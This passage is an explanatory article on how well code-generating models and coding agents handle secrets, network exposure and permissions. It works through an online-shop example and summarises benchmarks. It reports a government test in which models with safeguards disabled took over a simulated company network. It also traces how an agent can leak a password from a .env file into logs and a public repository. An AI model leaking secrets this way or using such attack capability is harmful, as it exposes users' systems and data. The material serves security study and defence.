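# How Well Code-Generating Models Understand Secrets, Networks and Access Control

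## The security facts that generated code depends on

Code-generating models are language models that write programs, either from a request in ordinary language or from partly written code. People use them to finish a single line, to build and launch a whole application, and for tasks in between. The code can do exactly what the user asked and still be unsafe in its deployment, meaning the machines, networks and accounts on which it runs. Its safety depends on facts that the request seldom states: which strings of text are secret, which machines can reach each other, and who is allowed to do what. These facts are the code's *security context*. Knowing such a fact, finding it in a project and acting on it are separate abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

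### Models and agents

The first widely used products worked like autocomplete. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes them as suggesting a snippet to complete a line while the user types. GitHub launched the best known of them, Copilot, as a preview in mid-2021. Later models could hold a conversation, so a user could describe a function in plain language or paste in a snippet and ask the model to find errors. In both forms, the model returns text and a person decides whether to use it.

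A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop. The model may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but the software around it is different. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this software the harness. It opens files and runs commands at the model's request, then feeds the results back. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own agent, gives the example of fixing failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Without tools for these actions, the model "can only respond with text".

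Tools also change the harm a mistake can do. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI programming systems on six levels, from autocomplete to agents that start work on their own, and highlights two transitions between levels. At the first, the system begins to run commands, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At the second, the person stops approving individual actions and looks only at the finished result, which may already be a live application. Agents at the upper levels create cloud resources and put software into production. The levels describe how a system is used, so one product can be at several of them. They don't measure whether an agent stays within what its user meant to allow.

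### What the model has in front of it

A security fact can affect a model's output only if it was in the training data, is in the text the model receives, or is in a source the model can search. An autocomplete model receives little text. GitLab's *Code Suggestions contextual awareness* says that the company's completion feature uses the code before and after the cursor in the current file and, by default, the files open in other tabs. Including files that the current one imports is optional. Copilot's C++ completions drew on much the same material until August 2024, when GitHub (2024) added the header files that the open file refers to directly. Under such an arrangement, a file that lists which machines may contact the database has no influence on a suggestion unless the programmer has it open. GitLab also removes secrets in formats it recognises before sending the text to the model. This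 does little harm to the suggestions, because the model needs only an indication that a value is secret, not the value itself.

An agent can see much more. Claude Code can read every file in the project directory, the project's recent change history, and a file of standing instructions the team writes for it. It can also run any command the user could run in the terminal. Command output matters a lot for security because some facts aren't in any file. An agent with the right login can query a cloud provider for which servers exist and which accept connections from outside.

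Still, an agent could look up much more than it has in view when it writes a given line. A model works from a *context window*, the block of text that it can read at one time. Large projects do not fit, so, as Jha and colleagues explain, the surrounding software retrieves the pieces that seem most relevant. During long sessions, Claude Code compresses the earlier conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the start may be lost. An instruction such as "keep the database private", typed two hours earlier, may therefore no longer be in the context window.

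Vendors deliberately limit what agents can observe. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has no network access by default while it works, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The cloud version runs in a container isolated from the user's own machine, and OpenAI removes any secrets configured for that environment before the agent starts. These protections are sensible, but they also mean that an agent under the default settings cannot test whether a stranger could connect to the database and has to work it out from the files.

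### Secrets, networks and permissions

A *secret* is a value, such as a password, key or token, that lets whoever holds it access a system. The system checks only the value, so a thief with a copy gets the same access as the owner.

A *secrets manager* is a service that stores secrets and hands them to authorised programs when they run. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one. Instead of containing a password, the program's code calls the service to get it, and the service can replace the password on a schedule without any change to the program. Masaryk University's *Secrets Management In a Software Development Lifecycle* points out that something must still hold the secret on disk or in memory, where a person with enough access can extract it.

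*Infrastructure as code* means describing servers, networks, storage and permissions in files that a tool uses to create them. Because these files are text, a language model can write them. A security mistake in such a file becomes a vulnerability in the real system when the tool runs.

*Network segmentation* means dividing a network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs to. It limits *reachability*, which is whether traffic can get from one machine to another, directly or through others. Indirect routes are easy to miss. An intruder who takes over a web server can reach a database that server connects to, even if the database has no public address.

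*Access control* is the set of rules that determine which person or program may do what to which resource. Cloud providers often attach the rules to a *role*, a named bundle of permissions that a program takes on while it runs. Ji and colleagues note that these controls work only if the organisation clearly understands which permissions go with which individuals.

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. NIST's *least privilege*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, applies the principle to users and to processes that act on their behalf. The principle is meant to limit damage from honest errors as much as from attacks. A person or model has to know what the task is before applying it.

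### An online shop

Take a small online shop with three parts. A web server shows the products and takes orders. A customer database holds names, addresses and past purchases. A backup store keeps copies of the database. A scheduled program, the backup job, makes a new copy every night. After finishing the code, the owner opens a coding agent and types only "deploy the shop".

For the shop to work, the web server must have the database password, traffic must be able to pass between the two machines, and the web server's role must permit everything the server does. The owner's three words don't specify where to keep the password, which machines may reach the database, or what the role may do, so the agent has to decide. For each decision, at least two choices produce a working shop.

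| Decision | Works and is unsafe | Works and is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Where to keep the database password | In the web server's source code | In a secrets manager, from which the web server fetches it at run time |
| Which machines may reach the database | Any machine on the internet | The web server and the backup job |
| What the web server's role may do | Anything in the shop's cloud account | Fetch the one database password |

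The password decision is an old one. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and its entry *CWE-798* covers passwords and keys written into programs. The first example is a line of Java that opens a database connection with the username and password written out. The code "will run successfully", but anyone who has it can read the password. Shipping only the compiled program does not help, because a standard Java tool can print the password from it. In the shop's case, every developer and contractor with a copy of the project can read the password, and so could anyone else if the owner ever made the project public. Deleting the line later leaves the password in the project's history, so the only real fix is to change the password. The line alone does not show how much is at stake, though, because the password might be a throwaway for a test database on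 somebody's laptop.

An online shop's web server and database can look alike in a configuration file, but they need different network rules. The web server has to accept connections from anywhere because customers could be anywhere. The database should be closed to outside connections because nobody outside needs to reach it directly. If an agent opens both to the internet, the shop works at the first attempt, but only a password protects the customer records from strangers. If that password is also in the source code, anyone who gets a leaked copy of the project can read the records from anywhere. Closing the database to outside connections would make the leaked password far less useful.

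A rule can also be too strict. If an agent accounts for the web server but misses the backup job, it will write a rule that looks secure but stops the backups. The shop will keep running as before, so the owner may not find out until a backup is needed. Writing a safe rule therefore requires information about this particular shop as well as general caution.

For the third decision, broad permissions avoid permission errors, but they also let an intruder who takes over the web server delete the database and then the backups. AWS recommends one role for creating and replacing a secret and another, used by the running program, that can only retrieve it. The web server needs the second role. The database has its own permissions, and MITRE advises limiting the password to actions that are valid for the program using it. The shop's password should allow looking up products and recording orders,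 but not erasing the customer table.

An ordinary test that browses the catalogue, places an order and checks the confirmation will pass for both columns of the table. The difference appears only when someone tries something that should fail, such as connecting to the database from an outside machine or using the web server's role to delete a backup. The unsafe column is not always a serious mistake. It might do no harm in a classroom demonstration that uses invented customers and runs for an afternoon. The shop's code alone does not show which case applies, so the agent has to find out, ask, or choose the safe version without knowing.

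### The first studies

Early research was narrower than this and tested models on isolated pieces of code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave the preview version of Copilot 89 short, unfinished programs, each written so that a natural completion could contain a known weakness. They checked the 1,689 resulting programs with a code scanner and by hand, and found the weakness in about 40%. The results depended partly on the surrounding text. When Copilot had to finish a check for whether a web user was a moderator, 11 of 22 completions contained hard-coded credentials. When the file already loaded its database credentials from environment variables, which are settings supplied from outside the code, only 1 of 22 did. Pearce and colleagues suspect that good practices tend to appear together in public code, which would mean that Copilot improved by matching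 the nearby text. Ji and colleagues found bugs in almost half the snippets they generated in early 2024 with five models, including GPT-4. All of these models are long out of date, but the method is still limited because an isolated snippet has no deployment around it. Pearce and colleagues excluded weaknesses that require reasoning beyond a single file. They also left out missing authorisation checks and unsafe default permissions, which they considered faults of architecture more than of code. Such a test could have caught the shop's password in the source code, but not the exposed database or an overly broad role, because it included no network or roles.

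## What it means for a model to understand security context

How far to trust a model with a deployment depends on behaviour that a tester can check, so the decision doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute over whether language models can understand anything. A model can be said to understand a piece of security context if it can state the general rule, identifies without prompting that the rule matters to the task, finds the local fact that the rule depends on, and applies the rule to that fact correctly.

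### Four stages and the gaps between them

The online shop's database can serve as a test of each stage.

| Stage | Test | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rule | Ask whether a customer database should accept connections from the internet | The model sees no problem |
| Noticing that it matters | Type only "deploy the shop" and look for any attention to who can reach the database | The model writes a working configuration and never considers the question |
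| Finding the local fact | Check which programs the model lists as needing the database | The model lists the web server and misses the backup job |
| Applying the rule | Try to connect from outside, then run the backup | The new rule is right, but an older and broader one still lets everybody in |

A model can pass the test in any row and fail the one in the next. Exam-style questions test only the top row, and models do well on them. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on secure code generation, built 6,382 questions from 456 published secure-coding rules and found that models scored far above chance. Models that scored better also tended to write safer code, but models did much worse at writing code that would withstand an attack than at answering the questions. Some programs contained the recommended defence but were still open to attack, because the general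 rule didn't specify how to protect that particular operation.

The remedy depends on which stage failed. A model that doesn't know a rule needs training or documentation, while one that overlooks a rule it knows may need only a reminder. If the model lacks a local fact, it needs access to the cloud account or a person who can answer questions. If it has all of this and still writes the check incorrectly, someone has to test the running system to find the error.

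A model can also succeed in the bottom row by luck. If it closes every database by habit, it will protect the shop's records without having checked anything about the deployment, but it will also stop the backups. A better test is to give the model the same request twice, with one fact about the deployment changed, and see whether the code changes accordingly. If the changed fact is irrelevant, such as the server's name, the code should stay the same.

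### Three hard cases

A computer usually has several network addresses, and a program that accepts connections has to listen on at least one of them. Only programs on the same machine can connect to it through the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. The setting 0.0.0.0 makes the program listen on every address. A developer who uses this setting for a test database on a laptop exposes the database to other devices on the same network, which at home may be just a phone and a printer. The same setting on a public server with no firewall exposes the database to the whole internet. In a container, an isolated package with its own network address, the setting may be necessary, because a program that listens only on the container's loopback address can't receive traffic from outside the container.

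Fixed rules handle security context badly. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that write infrastructure as code, counts 0.0.0.0 as a weakness whenever a script assigns it to a database server or cloud service. It also notes that the scanner used for its data sometimes mistook the digits 000000000 for that address. In *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair* (Pasquale, Sabetta and colleagues, 2025), Katja Tuma writes that scanners for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, may similarly flag network access that a monitoring program needs to work. A model that flags every 0.0.0.0 therefore applies the rule and identifies where it might matter, but does so without finding out anything about the deployment. A benchmark with labels from such a scanner would still mark the model correct.

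A model may be unable to tell whether a key in code is live or a placeholder. Many services issue keys in a fixed format, and their documentation may print an invented key in the same format, so the two can differ only in characters that mean nothing to a reader. A file name or a nearby comment gives a hint, but people do paste live keys into example files. The model could check by trying to log in to the service, but the user may not have allowed that. A fair definition of understanding can therefore require only that the model act sensibly when it can't find out. It should move the value out of the code and tell the user why, because treating a placeholder as live wastes a few minutes, whereas treating a live key as a placeholder may give a stranger access to the account.

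Narrowing an administrator role to follow least privilege is wasted work in a throwaway test account that holds no data, has no link to any other account and closes on Friday. But each of those conditions needs checking, because some test accounts have standing access to production. People also copy test scripts into real deployments months later, which nobody can predict from the files. One model might grant the role and state its assumptions, while another grants it without comment. Their configuration files are identical, but only the first model's user can see the assumptions and correct them. A grader who reads only the files will score the two models the same.

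### The argument that models cannot understand security

TechRadar's *AI models can’t fully understand security*, a 2026 opinion article by the chief technology officer of Veracode, a company that sells code-security testing, holds that no model will ever pass. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model predicts text, so it can learn syntax.
2. Security depends on meaning: which data is dangerous, and why.
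3. Training does not supply that meaning. Public code includes vulnerable programs, some of them deliberate teaching exercises, and no label separates them from sound code.
4. Security also depends on the wider application, which is more than a context window can hold.
5. Models therefore cannot comprehend security, and larger ones will not either.

As evidence, the article cites Veracode's finding that models produce secure code 55% of the time. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI all scored between 50% and 59%, and their code became more functional with little or no improvement in security.

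Code-generating models do work by predicting text, but this proves little about whether they understand security context, because it doesn't limit what their output can depend on. To predict how a correct firewall rule ends, a model has to take account of which machines need access to the database. Whether a given model does this has to be tested.

Unlabelled training data may well explain why models write insecure code by default, but models can still recognise many of the flaws they produce. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reviewed programs they had written themselves and caught 70 of the 89 flaws, or 78.7%. Yet an explicit instruction to write secure code improved the results by only 4 percentage points on average.

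The sceptic's strongest argument is about context. Joanna Santos and Antonino Sabetta also made it, in the column by Pasquale and colleagues. At the time GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and they doubted that even a million would be enough, because a model must also work out an application's structure and purpose. But an agent that can search doesn't need to hold a whole project at once, any more than an engineer does. It needs to know what to look for. The argument then depends on whether a model can find local facts, which may differ between a model and its successor, so it doesn't show that models can never understand security context.

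### Skill on request

The strongest evidence of ability comes from attack tests. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models began with a network connection and no login to the company's systems. They were told only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines.

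GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, so five hours was not typical. To get from that start to that objective, a model has to learn which machines accept connections from which others and what each account is allowed to do. These are the kind of facts about meaning and context that the sceptic says models cannot grasp.

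The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions. The machines ran automated protection, but no human or AI security team was there to respond. One Windows defence for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent patches. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud login service, real users or leftover old systems. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services sooner than the institute had intended. These advantages make it hard to say how the models would fare against a real company, but they matter less for judging understanding, because the models still had to make sense of an unfamiliar network.

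The test could not measure whether a model notices security issues when the task doesn't point to them. An instruction to take over a network makes every password, open connection and permission relevant from the start, while an instruction to "deploy the shop" does not. The model can also see when an attack fails and try something else, but an exposed database produces no error. Whoever deploys the shop also has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one.

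Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested whether agents write secure code without being asked to. They removed the code affected by 150 known vulnerabilities from its projects and had six agents write replacements, as a single function, as whole files, or as a larger part of the project. The 450 task descriptions covered only what the code should do. Hidden tests checked that the code worked and replayed an attack on the running program. Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was working and secure in 25.1% of tasks. The agents almost never got the security right when it depended on a policy that nobody had stated, as in the shop owner's case.

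Models should do better than 25% on routine code, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases that earlier programmers had got wrong. The two results also don't cover the same models. This benchmark included GPT-5.6 Sol but neither Astra model. The Astra models may be more careful, but their success as attackers doesn't show that they are.

### Experiments that separate knowing from doing

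Li and colleagues tested the same knowledge in two tasks, using 148 infrastructure scripts that contained 229 examples of nine types of weakness, including hard-coded secrets, unrestricted addresses and administrator rights by default. For inspection, a model read a script and marked its weaknesses. For generation, it wrote a script from a description and reported any weaknesses in the result. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of their warnings that were correct with the share of real weaknesses they caught. A perfect score is 1.

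The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.592 overall when inspecting scripts and 0.549 when generating them. That gap is small, but for unrestricted addresses the scores were 0.941 and 0.744. Both tasks included an instruction to look for weaknesses. When Li and colleagues asked only for a script, the models rarely mentioned any weaknesses.

Training made the difference between inspecting scripts and generating them clearer. CodeLlama, a small open model, began at 0.303 for inspection and 0.276 for generation. Training on inspection examples alone raised its inspection score to 0.850, but its generation score fell to 0.244. Training on examples of both tasks raised the scores to 0.858 for inspection and 0.771 for generation. Learning to spot weaknesses in existing scripts therefore did not carry over to writing secure ones. The models are long out of date, and the generation score gives credit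 for warnings, so even a script containing a password counts as a success if a comment warns about it.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, October 2026) tested newer models by attacking the code they wrote. It draws on CWEval, a public set of 119 short programming tasks in five languages, each with a functional test and a security test. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote five answers to every task from a request that did not mention security. Of the answers that passed the functional test, 29.2% failed the security test.

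In one task, Al Mamun and Uddin asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to write a function that stores a user's value in a web response header, a line of information sent along with a page. If the value contains a line break, an attacker can add further headers. The model did not check for line breaks in any of its five attempts. When the researchers gave it descriptions of weaknesses that might be relevant, it blocked line breaks, but in four of five attempts it also rejected ordinary lists of preferred languages. The model first failed to notice the rule and then misapplied it, but a security test alone would have recorded only an improvement.

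Al Mamun and Uddin's own system searches more carefully for relevant weaknesses, writes tests before it writes the code, and uses any failures to repair the code. On average, it raised the share of samples that were both working and secure from about 52% to 71.6% for the four open-weight models. For Gemma-4-26B, the share rose from 49.9% to 72.3% before any test results came back, and to 77.1% afterwards. Most of the benefit came from telling the model what might go wrong rather than from self-testing, although the descriptions of weaknesses may also have taught these fairly small models something new.

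A current commercial model did much better on the same plain request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 84.7% of samples worked and 81.2% were both working and secure, so only about 4% of the working samples failed the security test. This is a real advance, but CWEval has been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen its tasks in training. The tasks are also isolated functions, so they hardly test the search for local facts. Even with this model, a general reminder helped little. Al Mamun and Uddin ran it inside Claude Code on 48 of the tasks and told it to write secure as well as working code. The share passing the security test rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%, and the share that did both barely changed.

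If models often know a rule and fail to think of it, training them to think of it should help. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, tried this with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Because the working is text, Wang and colleagues could search it for signs of attention to security. They compared four conditions on CWEval, here for an open-weight model called QwQ 32B:

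| Condition | Working-out mentions security | Secure share of working code | Both working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 45.5% | 57.5% | 48.2% |
| General reminder to be secure | 67.7% | 66.1% | 54.1% |
| Instruction to list possible weaknesses, then draft and revise | 99.8% | 77.6% | 60.7% |
| Plain request, after training | 100.0% | 87.5% | 62.2% |

The search was broad and counted words such as "validation" and "encode" as mentions of security. On a stricter count, the untrained model's reasoning mentioned only 14.5% of the specific weaknesses the tasks tested. The third row is the most informative because its instruction named no weakness, so QwQ already had everything it needed to go from 57.5% to 77.6%.

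Wang and colleagues selected 1,327 ordinary programming problems in which a security flaw was possible. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, solved them under the list-and-revise instruction. They then trained QwQ on those solutions with the instruction removed, so that it would learn to reason this way without being prompted. Some of the gain may come from knowledge that DeepSeek passed on. But training QwQ on its own reasoning still raised the secure share to 74.9%, which suggests that much of what it learned was a habit. Training on DeepSeek's solutions also lowered QwQ's score on a general programming benchmark from 59.4% to 52.6%.

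Wang and colleagues also tried training on solutions to prompts that named the weakness in each task. Naming the weakness gave the best results when they prompted the untrained model, but the solutions made worse training data. The model learned to take the weakness as given instead of looking for one.

Teams that can't retrain a model can give it written security requirements along with each task. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes experiments in which coding agents and models received the requirements that applied to their task, and security improved on two benchmarks without any change to the models. Written requirements can also include facts that a model could not have learned in training, such as a particular shop's nightly backup job.

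## Passwords and keys in the code that models write

Keeping passwords out of source code is one of the oldest and simplest rules in software security, and current models readily state it. Secrets are therefore a good test of whether models follow rules they can state. Following this rule still takes judgement, because the model must identify which strings are secret, and the user may have supplied them.

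### Secrets and strings that look like them

The shop's web server might connect to its database with a single line of text, called a connection string:

`postgresql://shop_web:t7Kq29vLmXe4@db.shop.internal/orders`

Only `t7Kq29vLmXe4` is a secret. The username `shop_web` and the address `db.shop.internal` are *identifiers*, which specify an account and a machine but do not give access to either. Some identifiers look like secrets. An AWS access key has two parts, an ID and a secret, and both are long strings of random-looking characters, often on adjacent lines. The payments company Stripe gives each merchant a publishable key, which belongs in the web page that customers load, and a secret key, which must never appear there.

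A *placeholder*, such as `YOUR_PASSWORD`, marks where a secret should go. A *reference*, such as `SHOP_DB_PASSWORD`, is a name the program uses to look up the secret. Both are safe to publish, but a placeholder can turn into a real secret. *VibeGuard* (2026), a proposal for checking generated code before release, notes that models often write placeholder credentials that compile and run. The user may then replace the placeholder with the real value and leave it in the code. If a model writes `changeme` both in the web server's code and in the script that creates the database, `changeme` is the shop's actual password, and it is easy to guess.

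### Three ways to supply the shop's password

In Python, the web server could get its password in any of these ways:

```python
# Written in the code
password = "t7Kq29vLmXe4"

# Read from an environment variable
password = os.environ["SHOP_DB_PASSWORD"]

# Fetched from a secrets manager
password = manager.get_secret_value(SecretId="shop/database")["SecretString"]
```

| Method | What a copy of the code reveals | Who else could get the password |
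|---|---|---|
| Written in the code | The password | Anyone with an old version of the project or a package built from it |
| Environment variable | The variable's name | Anyone who can read the server's settings or the file that sets the variable |
| Secrets manager | The secret's name | Anyone who can act as the web server or who administers the manager |

An environment variable protects the password less than it may seem to. The web server normally passes its variables to any program it starts, and error reports sometimes include them. On a developer's laptop, the value often comes from a file called `.env` in the project folder, and uploading that file with the rest of the project publishes the password, just as writing it in the code would.

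A web server must prove its identity before it can fetch anything from a secrets manager. On AWS, the server can do this with its role, so it needs no extra password. A model that doesn't use the role may write a key for the secrets manager into the code, which leaves a more powerful secret in the same exposed place. None of the three methods stops an intruder who controls the running web server, because the server needs the password to work.

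The harm from a leaked secret depends on what it opens. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) rate the severity of hard-coded credentials at 9.8 out of 10, based on the scores of known vulnerabilities of that type. But GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and managing secrets, reports in its yearly count, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), that about 10% of working secrets, such as keys to isolated test systems, do little harm if they leak. More than 64% of the leaked credentials that worked in 2022 still worked when GitGuardian retested them in January 2026. Teams put off replacing a key when copies of it are scattered through build systems and other projects, because anything still using the old key will stop working.

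### Why models write secrets into code

Models learn from public code, which contains many passwords. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. Official setup guides for MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, can also set a bad example because they often show a key typed straight into a settings file.

Tutorials also favour code that runs immediately. A reader can put a key in the code by editing one line, whereas using an environment variable means leaving the file, setting the variable and perhaps restarting the program. Someone writing a five-minute introduction has good reason to skip those steps, and a model trained on many such introductions will probably skip them too. This is an inference, because it is hard to trace a line of output back to the training examples behind it, but the available tests are consistent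 with this explanation.

The best-known of them, from December 2024, is a trial by Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner called TruffleHog. *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys* (Leon, 2024) describes how Leon asked nine or ten popular models (the article gives both numbers) for Python code to send a message through the workplace chat service Slack and to make a $1 charge through Stripe. Both tasks need an API key, a secret that lets a program use another company's service. Most of the models wrote the key into the code, though the newest did best. Stripe's documentation recommended doing this at the time, which could explain the Stripe answers. But hard-coded keys were still common for Slack, whose documentation recommended environment variables, so the models were not simply following the official instructions.

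The prompts contained no keys, so the models presumably wrote placeholders and leaked nothing themselves. The danger would come when a user replaced a placeholder with a real key. Two prompts are also too few to give a reliable rate.

Leon then gave GPT-4o the same requests in two parts of the code editor VS Code, the editing view and the chat view. It used environment variables in the editing view, so it could evidently write the safe version, but it hard-coded the keys in the chat view. Neither view's standing instructions mentioned security. VS Code detected the hard-coded credentials in the chat answer but only added a small line reading "1 vulnerability", which Leon overlooked about ten times.

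No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 models. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, and its newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025. Five models completed partly written web programs, including one designed to lead a model to hard-code a credential. Training the models on secure examples removed more weaknesses than changing the prompt did, but no method worked for every model and program, and some fixes introduced new weaknesses.

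Newer agents still imitate the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 on 96 tasks. Each agent built a new web application in a project that already contained finished, unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of results that were both correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4%. The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects, where the agents had to fill in missing code and similar code existed elsewhere. In those projects, the secure share was 35.4% lower on average when the similar code was insecure.

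Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, and they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code, the agents attributed the choice to following other code in 76.5% of cases. Telling agents to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but did not end it. The web tasks covered poorly protected passwords but not hard-coded ones, so the results apply to hard-coded secrets only by analogy. They are consistent with the 2021 Copilot experiment, in which hard-coded credentials almost disappeared when the file already loaded credentials from the environment. An old script containing a password could therefore undo some of the benefit of a better model.

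Early completion tools could reproduce other people's secrets from their training data. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested completion tools with prompts built from public code files that had contained credentials, covering 18 types of secret. Two of the credentials the tools produced still worked. A reproduced credential puts its original owner at risk, while a hard-coded password exposes the user's own system.

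### The Claude Code figures

GitGuardian also found an exposed secret in 1.5% of the 1.94 billion public commits made in 2025, and in 3.2% of the commits that Claude Code co-authored. Several things could explain this gap besides the model writing secrets into code more often than people do.

One is that, from April 2025, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as the rest, so the difference per line of code may have been small. GitGuardian is inconsistent about whether commit lengths had evened out by the end of the year.

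The users may also have differed. GitGuardian reports that 54% of developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) suggests that less experienced developers may ignore an AI tool's warnings or tell it to include a secret. That is plausible, but the company gives no leak rates by experience level, so the size of the effect is unknown.

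The type of project may also affect how often keys leak. A new application that connects to a hosted database, a payment service and two AI companies needs at least four keys, while a correction to an old mathematics library needs none. Leaks of keys for Supabase, a hosted database service popular for AI-built applications, grew by 992% in 2025. If people used Claude Code mainly for new applications like this, its commits would have leaked keys more often even if the model handled each key as well as a person would.

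GitGuardian identified the commits by a "Co-Authored-By" line that names Claude. This line shows that the tool took part in the commit, but not whether it added the secret. The user may have pasted the key in. Users can also remove the "Co-Authored-By" line, so GitGuardian may have counted some AI-written code in the baseline.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in making leaks look alarming, but it qualifies the headline number on its own blog. It writes that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept and publish.

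The yearly figure also conflicts with the monthly ones. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 per 1,000 in December, level with the human rate. The yearly rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the August peak, which is impossible if both figures cover the same commits. December had about a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits, so the monthly figures imply a yearly average of no more than about 26 per 1,000. GitGuardian does not explain the discrepancy.

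The rate fell in the second half of the year. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) notes that the two rates began to converge around September, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. GitGuardian suggests that either the model or the workflow around it had improved. But the release came in late September, after the July and August peak. The users were also changing quickly, as Claude Code's monthly commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. A broader mix of people and projects could have lowered the rate without any improvement in the model.

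The figures show that commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets into public code, and that for part of 2025 they did so at a higher rate than other commits. Measuring how much the model contributed would require giving similar developers the same tasks with and without it. The figures also come from 2025 models, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

### Secrets that users paste in

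Chat records show the user's part more directly. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that contained code. A search for text that resembled an API key or was labelled as a secret matched 1,380 conversations. Many of the matches were placeholders that the model had left for the user to fill in.

To remove these, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on 100,000 invented strings, half of them realistic keys and half obvious fakes. It relied most on how many digits a string had and how random it looked. It was right 99.7% of the time on other invented strings. It kept 209 of the real conversations, but a manual check found actual API secrets in only 111 of them.

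Users had supplied the secrets in 84 of the 111 conversations, or about three quarters. Those 84 conversations contained only 34 different keys because some users sent the same prompt repeatedly, so the share of distinct keys that came from users is unclear. ChatGPT may not have invented or remembered the keys in the other 27 conversations, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues credited a secret to the user only when it closely matched the user's text, and this method could have missed some. The ChatGPT versions are long out of date, but people still have the same reason to paste a key, which is to get code that works without further editing.

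A model that recognises a live key in a request can't undo the sharing, but it can avoid making more copies. The sensible response is to write the code with a reference to the key, explain how to set the value, and leave the key out of the reply. A coding agent also has to keep the key out of logs and settings files. Refusing would gain nothing, since the user would still need the code and would probably type the key into it by hand.

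The model should also advise the user to replace the key, because the conversation now contains a copy of it. The keys in the ChatGPT study appeared in a public collection of conversations without anyone committing them to a project, and some were still in use when the researchers wrote up the study.

Some users will want the key in the code anyway, perhaps for a ten-minute test. That is reasonable if the key is their own and gives access to nothing important, but the model usually can't verify this, and the key may belong to someone else. GitGuardian linked 1,834 secrets in critical or highly sensitive incidents to developers associated with 13 consulting firms, which routinely hold their clients' credentials. A model could therefore use a reference to the key by default, mention the risk once, and hard-code the key only if the user asks again.

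Too much caution also causes problems. If the shop's owner pastes in Stripe's publishable key and the model hides it on the server as though it were secret, the checkout page will not have the key it needs and customers cannot pay.

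## Passwords and keys that agents meet while working

A coding agent can leak a password without writing it into any program. Agents read settings files, run commands and keep records of both, so a secret in one of these places can spread to the others. Even if the shop's web server fetches its password in the recommended way, so that the source code doesn't contain it, the password could still end up on a public website.

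### From a settings file to a public repository

Suppose the shop's order page stops working and the owner asks an agent to find out why. The owner keeps the database password in a `.env` file and has set git, the program that records the project's history, to ignore that file. The password could then travel like this:

1. It starts in `.env`, on the owner's laptop.
2. The agent suspects a wrong setting and runs a command that prints the whole file.
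3. The harness captures the printed text and adds it to the model's context. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the password goes there too, and goes again with each later request until the text drops out of the context.
4. To test the connection, the agent proposes a command with the password typed into it. The owner approves, and the harness saves the command in a transcript of the session and possibly in a list of approved commands.
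5. The owner tells the agent to commit everything and push it to a public repository, as GitHub calls a stored project. If the transcript or the list is in the project folder and git isn't ignoring it, anyone can now read the password.

The command in step 4 might look like the first of these lines. The second does the same thing if the agent has loaded `.env` into the shell, the program that runs its commands.

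```
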